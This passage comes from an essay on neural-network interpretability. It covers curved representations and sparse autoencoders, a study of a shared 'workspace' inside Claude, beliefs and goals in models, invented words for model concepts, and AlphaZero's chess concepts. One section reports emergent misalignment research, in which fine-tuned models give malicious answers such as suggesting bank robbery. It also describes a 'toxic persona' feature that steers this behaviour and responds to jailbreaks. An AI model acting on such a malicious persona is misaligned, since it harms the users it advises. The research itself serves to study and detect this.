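Hendrycks and Hiscott go further, claiming that models often behave largely the same when researchers remove entire layers. They take this to show that we learn far less from individual components than from how they are organised. They give no figures, and the residual stream may explain this more simply. If we remove one layer out of 80, the later layers can still read everything the earlier ones wrote to the stream.

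It also matters what we count as the same behaviour. A model with a missing layer might still write fluent English but fail at two-step reasoning, and we wouldn't notice the failure on most ordinary text.

### Curved representations

Representation engineering usually looks for straight directions, but some representations are curved. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, cite growing evidence that many concepts lie along manifolds, which are curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents. For example, Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle.

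Suppose January is at the point (1, 0) on such a circle and the months follow at intervals of 30°. April is then at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). The straight step from January to April is (−1, 1). If "three months later" were a single direction, we could add the same step to July and get October, which is at (0, −1). Instead we get (−2, 1), which is far outside the circle and closest in angle to June. To reach October, we have to rotate July by 90° around the circle.

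Steering in a straight line can therefore push a model into states that don't correspond to anything it normally represents. Goodfire (2026) reports work by Wurgaft and colleagues in which steering along curved manifolds changed behaviour more cleanly and precisely than linear steering. This suggests that the manifold's shape matters to how the model uses the information. But successful steering doesn't by itself show what a curved shape or a straight direction represents.

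Curves are also awkward for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe activations as sums of straight directions. An SAE could describe every month with four units that point right, up, left and down. March, at 60°, would need the "right" unit at a strength of 0.5 and the "up" unit at 0.87, for a total of 1.37. The "right" unit would be active from November to March, so someone might label it "winter", although the model was only representing position in the year. An SAE with more units could give each month its own unit, for a total strength of only 1. The penalty on total strength favours this description, which loses the order of the months unless we compare the units' directions.

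Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* tests this on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and other shapes. No single SAE unit captured a whole curved shape, but a group of units could reconstruct one, in one of three ways depending on how many directions the SAE used. For some purposes, the shape is therefore a better unit of analysis than the individual features, though researchers can still recover it from them. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that an SAE tends to find only the kinds of concept that fit its built-in assumptions. Goodfire has also introduced "block-sparse" methods for concepts such as "tree", which vary in several ways at once.

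We have to look at many neurons together to see that a network's representations of the months form a circle. Even an accurate list of what each neuron does wouldn't show this.

### A workspace in Claude

In July, Anthropic published the most ambitious population-level claim of 2026. Gurnee and colleagues drew on global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which the brain has many specialised, parallel processors, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processors can read. They asked whether Claude has an internal store of information that plays a similar role. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

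They began by looking for information that the model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would change $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over positions and over 1,000 prompts.

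Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into scores gives one direction for each token. The direction for "spider" is the change at layer $\ell$ that, on average, raises the score of "spider" fastest. The average matters because a change might raise that score in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence. These are the simpler directions the researchers used to split up their concept directions.

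In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the stream. Yet the model seems to use them for much more than choosing its next word. In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

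Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the middle step gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which is evidence against the idea that the "spider" direction worked only because it overlapped with the direction for "8".

The researchers also tested whether different parts of the model could use the same direction. They replaced the direction for France with the one for China while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Every answer changed accordingly, as it should if a single representation serves all these purposes. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their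 strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. This is good evidence that some representations are shared, but not that all of the model's reasoning uses them.

The most informative result is that the swaps affected some tasks but not others. Given a passage in Spanish, the model represented "Spanish" in this form whatever the task. When the researchers swapped in "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when prompted for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when prompted to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model had the same information in two forms, or could at least use it by two routes, and only one of them ran through these directions.

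When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position, the model could still judge a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero in the strongest version of the test. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

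Individual components matter to this structure as well. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best copy the directions from one position to another. Switching them off changed the model's most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But the model's success rate fell from 54% to 9% in a test where the researchers planted a concept in its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. A model can therefore keep nearly all its ordinary behaviour and still lose a specific ability when specific parts fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott overlook this possibility when they infer from the survival of overall behaviour that we can learn little from single components.

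Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the modern form of workspace theory, consider the finding a landmark. They also note a difference from their own theory, which predicts a special population of workspace neurons in the brain. In Claude, the workspace is a set of directions across ordinary neurons that also carry everything else, so it can't be identified by listing neurons.

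Nanda and two colleagues tried to repeat the work on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and he reports that they replicated the core claims, though some effects were weak. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, which he says could be because they made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable than the original model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so those results don't show that Qwen used the middle step. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory, and treats the directions as a rough approximation of it, since many concepts don't correspond to a single token.

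A reductionist can calculate these directions from the weights and a sample of text, and each is labeled with a token from the specification. We could even define the workspace without psychological vocabulary, as the set of directions that many later components read strongly. But we would still have to describe the tasks to learn that the model needs the workspace to name an author who wrote in Spanish and doesn't need it to write in Spanish.

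### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

The first of Hu and colleagues' five principles is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against the levels on either side, rather than decide in advance whether to work from the top or the bottom. If one neuron seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the population can still produce the behaviour without it. If a population pattern seems to explain the behaviour, they should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

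The other principles apply once someone has proposed a unit. Researchers should find out whether the model uses the information in the unit, not just whether it is present. They should also work out what job the unit does, not just whether it matters, and how different jobs depend on one another. They should look for what stays the same across conditions and models, and reconsider the unit if something else is more stable. At every stage, they should ask how much of a result comes from the way they measured it.

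In the question about the animal that spins webs, the proposed unit is the direction for "spider" in the middle layers. The swap to "ant" shows that the model uses this direction, and the order in which the swaps take effect supports the idea that it supplies the middle step. The measurement method finds only directions that correspond to single tokens, so it would miss a middle step that the model represents in some other way.

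Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP layers amplified the token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions but hardly amplified the output directions of single neurons, which favours populations over single neurons. But some layers amplified certain SAE features even more strongly than the token directions, which suggests that those features may match the model's real units more closely. The evidence on stability is mixed, because the swaps worked on three versions of Claude but gave no clear support for a middle step in Qwen.

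The "spider" direction still needs to be compared with small groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that map a city to its state, the same kind of middle step. Researchers could look for neurons that map web-spinning to spiders in a model where the swap works, and switch them off. If the answer then fails, they could restore only the "spider" direction. If the model answers 8 again, whichever neurons are off, then the neurons matter only because they produce the direction, and the direction is the better unit for explaining the answer. If it doesn't, the neurons must contribute something else.

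## Whether the higher-level concepts are human, psychological or new

People coined words such as "bridge" and "plural" for their own purposes, and a network trained to predict text may sort the world differently. Human languages differ even in how they divide up colours. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes a study of how speakers of different languages name the same chart of colour chips. Some languages divide the chart into a few broad colours and others into many narrow ones. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived divisions close to the real ones by assuming that each language balances accuracy against the number of distinctions it makes. A network for which other distinctions are useful could end up with different concepts, although researchers dispute whether networks strike this kind of balance.

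If explanations need higher-level concepts, they might need some that people don't yet have. But many explanations of AI systems rely on the much older concepts of belief and desire.

### Beliefs and goals

The easiest way to predict the moves of Dennett's glider-based chess computer is to assume that it wants to win and then look for a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance and defended it in a 1987 book of that name. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. The physical stance instead predicts a system from its physical state, and the design stance predicts it from what its parts are supposed to do. Dennett held that to really have beliefs is just to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

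The intentional stance relies on behaviour, so it can't settle questions about mechanism. A game-playing program that looks up every move in an enormous table could play exactly like one that searches for good moves, and we would have to attribute the same beliefs to both. The stance is also hard to apply to a language model that can take on a role. If someone asks a model to write as a flat-earther and it writes that the Earth is flat, we can't tell from the text alone whether it has a false belief or a true belief combined with a wish to follow instructions.

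Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to use a system's internal workings to find its propositional attitudes, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Paris is in France. Believing it, wanting it to be true and supposing it for the sake of argument are different propositional attitudes. Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" would both be active whether a system represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". His long-term goal is a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes as it works. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, and so acquires the goal of making that move.

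Most theories of what a mental state represents appeal to the information it carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella, and we explain this by saying that the model believes it is raining. For that explanation to be correct, some internal state would have to correlate with rain, or at least with reports of it, and the model would have to use that state as a belief. The state should lead the model to recommend an umbrella to a user who wants to stay dry, and to recommend going out now to a user who wants to photograph wet streets. A state that only made the word "umbrella" more likely would not count as a belief, however well it correlated with rain.

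A network trained to play the board game Othello comes close to passing this test on one narrow subject, the state of the board. Chalmers describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile on e4 instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

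Meng and colleagues edited a middle layer of GPT-J, a language model, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. So assuming that the model believes the tower is in Rome correctly predicts only some of its outputs.

A model's goals are harder to find than its beliefs. Researchers could train the Othello probes because they knew where the pieces were on the board, but nobody has a reliable list of a model's goals to train a probe on.

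A reductionist can object that the algorithm already predicts everything the system does. Chalmers agrees that algorithmic explanations often predict better, but replies that they don't give the system's reasons and may miss generalisations. For example, "there is a white tile on e4" groups many different activations that have the same effect on the network's moves, just as $z$ grouped the activations that led to an answer in French.

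Chalmers also allows attitudes in a looser sense that doesn't require a mind. Even a thermostat can then represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. But describing a thermostat this way adds almost nothing, because a description of its switch is just as short and covers the same cases.

What a network believes may also depend on the world outside it. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another chemical, XYZ. He argued in 1975 that when people there say "water", they mean XYZ. On this view, identical networks trained on the two planets would have different beliefs, and nobody could tell this from their weights. This seems to favour the anti-reductionist, but the difference between the liquids can't explain what the networks do, because they give the same output for the same input. Chalmers suggests that we can usually use a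 description that fits both networks, such as "the clear liquid around here".

### A model that turns malicious

Psychological terms are especially tempting when a model's behaviour changes in many ways at once. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means little more than unexpected. When the requests said that the insecure code was for a computer security class, the model did not become malicious.

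*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice caused none.

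To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most. They focused on the ten that most affected misalignment. The strongest, feature #10, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

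Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, so the model also picks up those characters' other habits.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts out 99% helpful character and 1% malicious character, and that the helpful one writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. If each example is treated as evidence about which character is writing, one piece of insecure code raises the malicious share to 34%, and a second to 96%. But if the request asks for the code for a security class, both characters would write it, so the example is no evidence of malice. Training adjusts weights and doesn't calculate these odds, but the calculation fits Betley and colleagues' result with the security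 class.

Other researchers have found the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues made models with 14 billion weights give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Turner and colleagues also tried restricting the training to a single matrix $W$, which could change only by adding a product of two lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$(W + uv^{\top})x = Wx + (v \cdot x)\,u$$

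For every input $x$, the change adds some multiple of the same list $u$. If such a small change can make a model malicious, the model was probably already capable of most of the malicious behaviour.

Another possible explanation is that the data may have carried traces of an instruction, since the bad answers usually came from a model that had been told to give them. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, which received only a score for each of its own answers. Rewarding bad answers still caused misalignment, so traces of an instruction can't fully explain it. The model sometimes mentioned a character such as a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

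Alternatively, the models may have a general direction for harmful behaviour, unrelated to characters. Turner and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation equally well. Some models' answers may also be jokes, since several of the ten features respond to sarcasm or satire. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in one of these features and gave more absurd answers.

Many uses of feature 10 don't depend on the word "persona". Someone who knew it only as a list of coefficients could still use it to steer the model or to warn of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, but misalignment didn't show up in their tests until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

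Calling the feature a "persona" does lead to further predictions. If it represents a character, it should respond when a prompt asks the model to play one. It responds strongly to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) that do this, but that was one reason for choosing the name, so it isn't an independent test. If the feature represents a character, training on good advice about one subject could also undo the effects of training on bad code. Misalignment in the model trained on insecure code fell to 0.5% after 35 short training steps on correct health advice, but we would expect the same if a single switch controlled harmful behaviour.

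A character's habits should also fit together. Steering with feature 10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which would suit a malicious but well-informed character. But no fine-tuned model had the same pattern of misbehaviour as any single feature. Each model may be a mixture of characters, but a mixture can fit almost any pattern if we can choose the proportions freely.

The best evidence for "persona" is that steering with feature 10 makes the model write like a comically evil character. If the feature were only a direction for harm, we would have no particular reason to expect that style. To test this further, researchers could ask the steered model about harmless topics, such as its favourite films, and see whether people who know only the character can predict the answers.

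### Concepts that people don't have yet

So far, all these labels come from existing language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should invent new words. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think the familiar word encourages people to assume the neuron matches the human concept, while a new word would remind them to look for differences. They don't expect larger models to converge on human concepts, because systems that surpass people may have concepts that people lack.

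They accept that any concept might be described in ordinary words, but say the description would be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", for instance, we couldn't form "houseboat". This makes a good case that new words are useful, but not that explanation is impossible without them.

To teach a model a new word, researchers add it to the model's list of tokens and give it its own list of numbers in the embedding. They train only those numbers, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contain the word. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't include the word. The model's specification now lists the word, but nobody can tell what it means from the numbers.

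One of their new words is an instruction to give varied answers. They tested it by having Google's Gemma model guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten guesses. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of having found the number was about 20%. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chances improved greatly.

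But variety is a human concept that the researchers taught the model. To learn a concept from the model instead, they trained a word for "good" on answers that Gemma had rated highly. Gemma rated answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not good" ones. It often gave its lowest scores to refusals. We learn part of what Gemma counts as good from this, but we can describe it in ordinary English.

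In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and incorrect ones. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but only 32% for a word that made Gemma overuse "like". English can easily express that instruction, so a poor description doesn't show that we lack words for a concept.

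Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The concept is just brevity, though no English speaker would have guessed that "lack" could convey it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

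Chess offers better evidence of unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero taught itself to play at a superhuman level without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in the network that distinguish the plans AlphaZero chooses from the ones it rejects. If $z_t^+$ is the list of activations $t$ moves into a chosen plan, and $z_t^-$ is the corresponding list for a rejected plan, they looked for a direction $v$ with

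$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

and with coefficients as small as possible in total. (In practice this needs a minimum margin, because a $v$ made entirely of zeros would also satisfy it.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers first tested whether each direction they had found was useful for teaching. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions that exemplified a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it chose the final version's moves in others. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions. To remove familiar concepts, they kept only the directions they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. That eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than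 2% of the original directions.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Three of the players had 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth had 16, so together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards.

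All four players improved, but the later puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had made that comparison with the student network. The lessons failed to teach at least one concept. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept.

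The concepts seem to be new mainly in how they combine old ones. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as improving a player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, which is closely related to "space", an idea chess players already talk about. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan is to gain space by advancing a pawn near its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". That grandmaster found AlphaZero's moves in none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

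The players learned from examples, without being given a new word or the coefficients of $v$. This suggests that people can acquire a concept from a network before anyone has named it, although a name would make the concept easier to discuss.

### Does the label describe the network?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that networks hold human concepts in single units. On his account, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies and if removing or changing it alters how the model uses the concept. He finds that single units often fail both tests. He adds that a network can do a task without having the expected concept. For example, one network learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

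However, Freiesleben's definition allows a part to consist of many units, and he thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. The toxic persona direction responds to dubious characters and affects whether the model behaves like one, so it does fairly well on both tests. His argument is therefore mainly a reason not to look for concepts one neuron at a time. The neuron studies of autumn 2026 suggest that even this conclusion may be too pessimistic for language models.

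More generally, a label may reflect the person who chose it. Räz discusses an image network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. A method called network dissection matched parts of the network to the concept "airplane". The method compares the image areas that most activate a neuron with areas labelled by another program. If that program has no label for what the neuron detects, the method may assign the closest available label. A person looking at the same areas might also see a plane where the network detects only a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

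Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial images. For example, researchers could show the network shiny pipes and dull-coloured planes. Some uncertainty will always remain, because many labels fit any finite set of images. This is a limited problem for explanation, because researchers can test any input on which two labels differ. If the labels match on every possible input and every effect, they lead to the same predictions, so researchers can use either one to predict.

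Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether a feature has a meaning of its own. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. Grindrod takes this to suggest holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Sparse autoencoders seem to suggest the opposite, that the meaning of "king" is made up of features such as "royal" and "masculine", each with its own independent meaning.

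Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild an activation from features doesn't make those features parts of its meaning. If we printed every English word on its own page and cut each page into ten strips, we could use some strips in several words, but the strips wouldn't mean anything. He also looks at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One of the four main features active on it represents forms of "grow", and another represents the ending "-ing". The "grow" feature seems to carry most of the meaning by itself, so the features haven't broken that meaning down into anything simpler. He concludes that features belong in the same web of similarities as words.

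Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected that holism makes meanings unstable, and that there is no good way to say when two meanings are merely similar. Grindrod answers by comparing a word's nearest neighbours. If eight of the ten words nearest to "salt" are the same in two models, "salt" means nearly the same in both. This comparison still works when someone rotates a model's residual stream, because the rotation changes the coefficients of the directions but not the angles between them.

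A single feature can explain an output even if holism is true. A banknote has value only as part of an economy, but handing one over still explains why someone got a coffee. Similarly, researchers who replace the "France" feature with the "China" feature inside Claude can predict its new answer without mapping how each feature relates to every other.

A reductionist can also accept holism, since the angles between directions are as easy to calculate as the coefficients. But relations within a network may not determine what its parts stand for. For example, the modular addition network still adds correctly if we rename its numbers in certain ways, so we can't tell from the relations between the numbers which one is 1 and which is 14. The relations between words in a language are much less regular, so far fewer ways of renaming them would work. But to know that a direction stands for salt,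 we still need to know what people use the word "salt" for.
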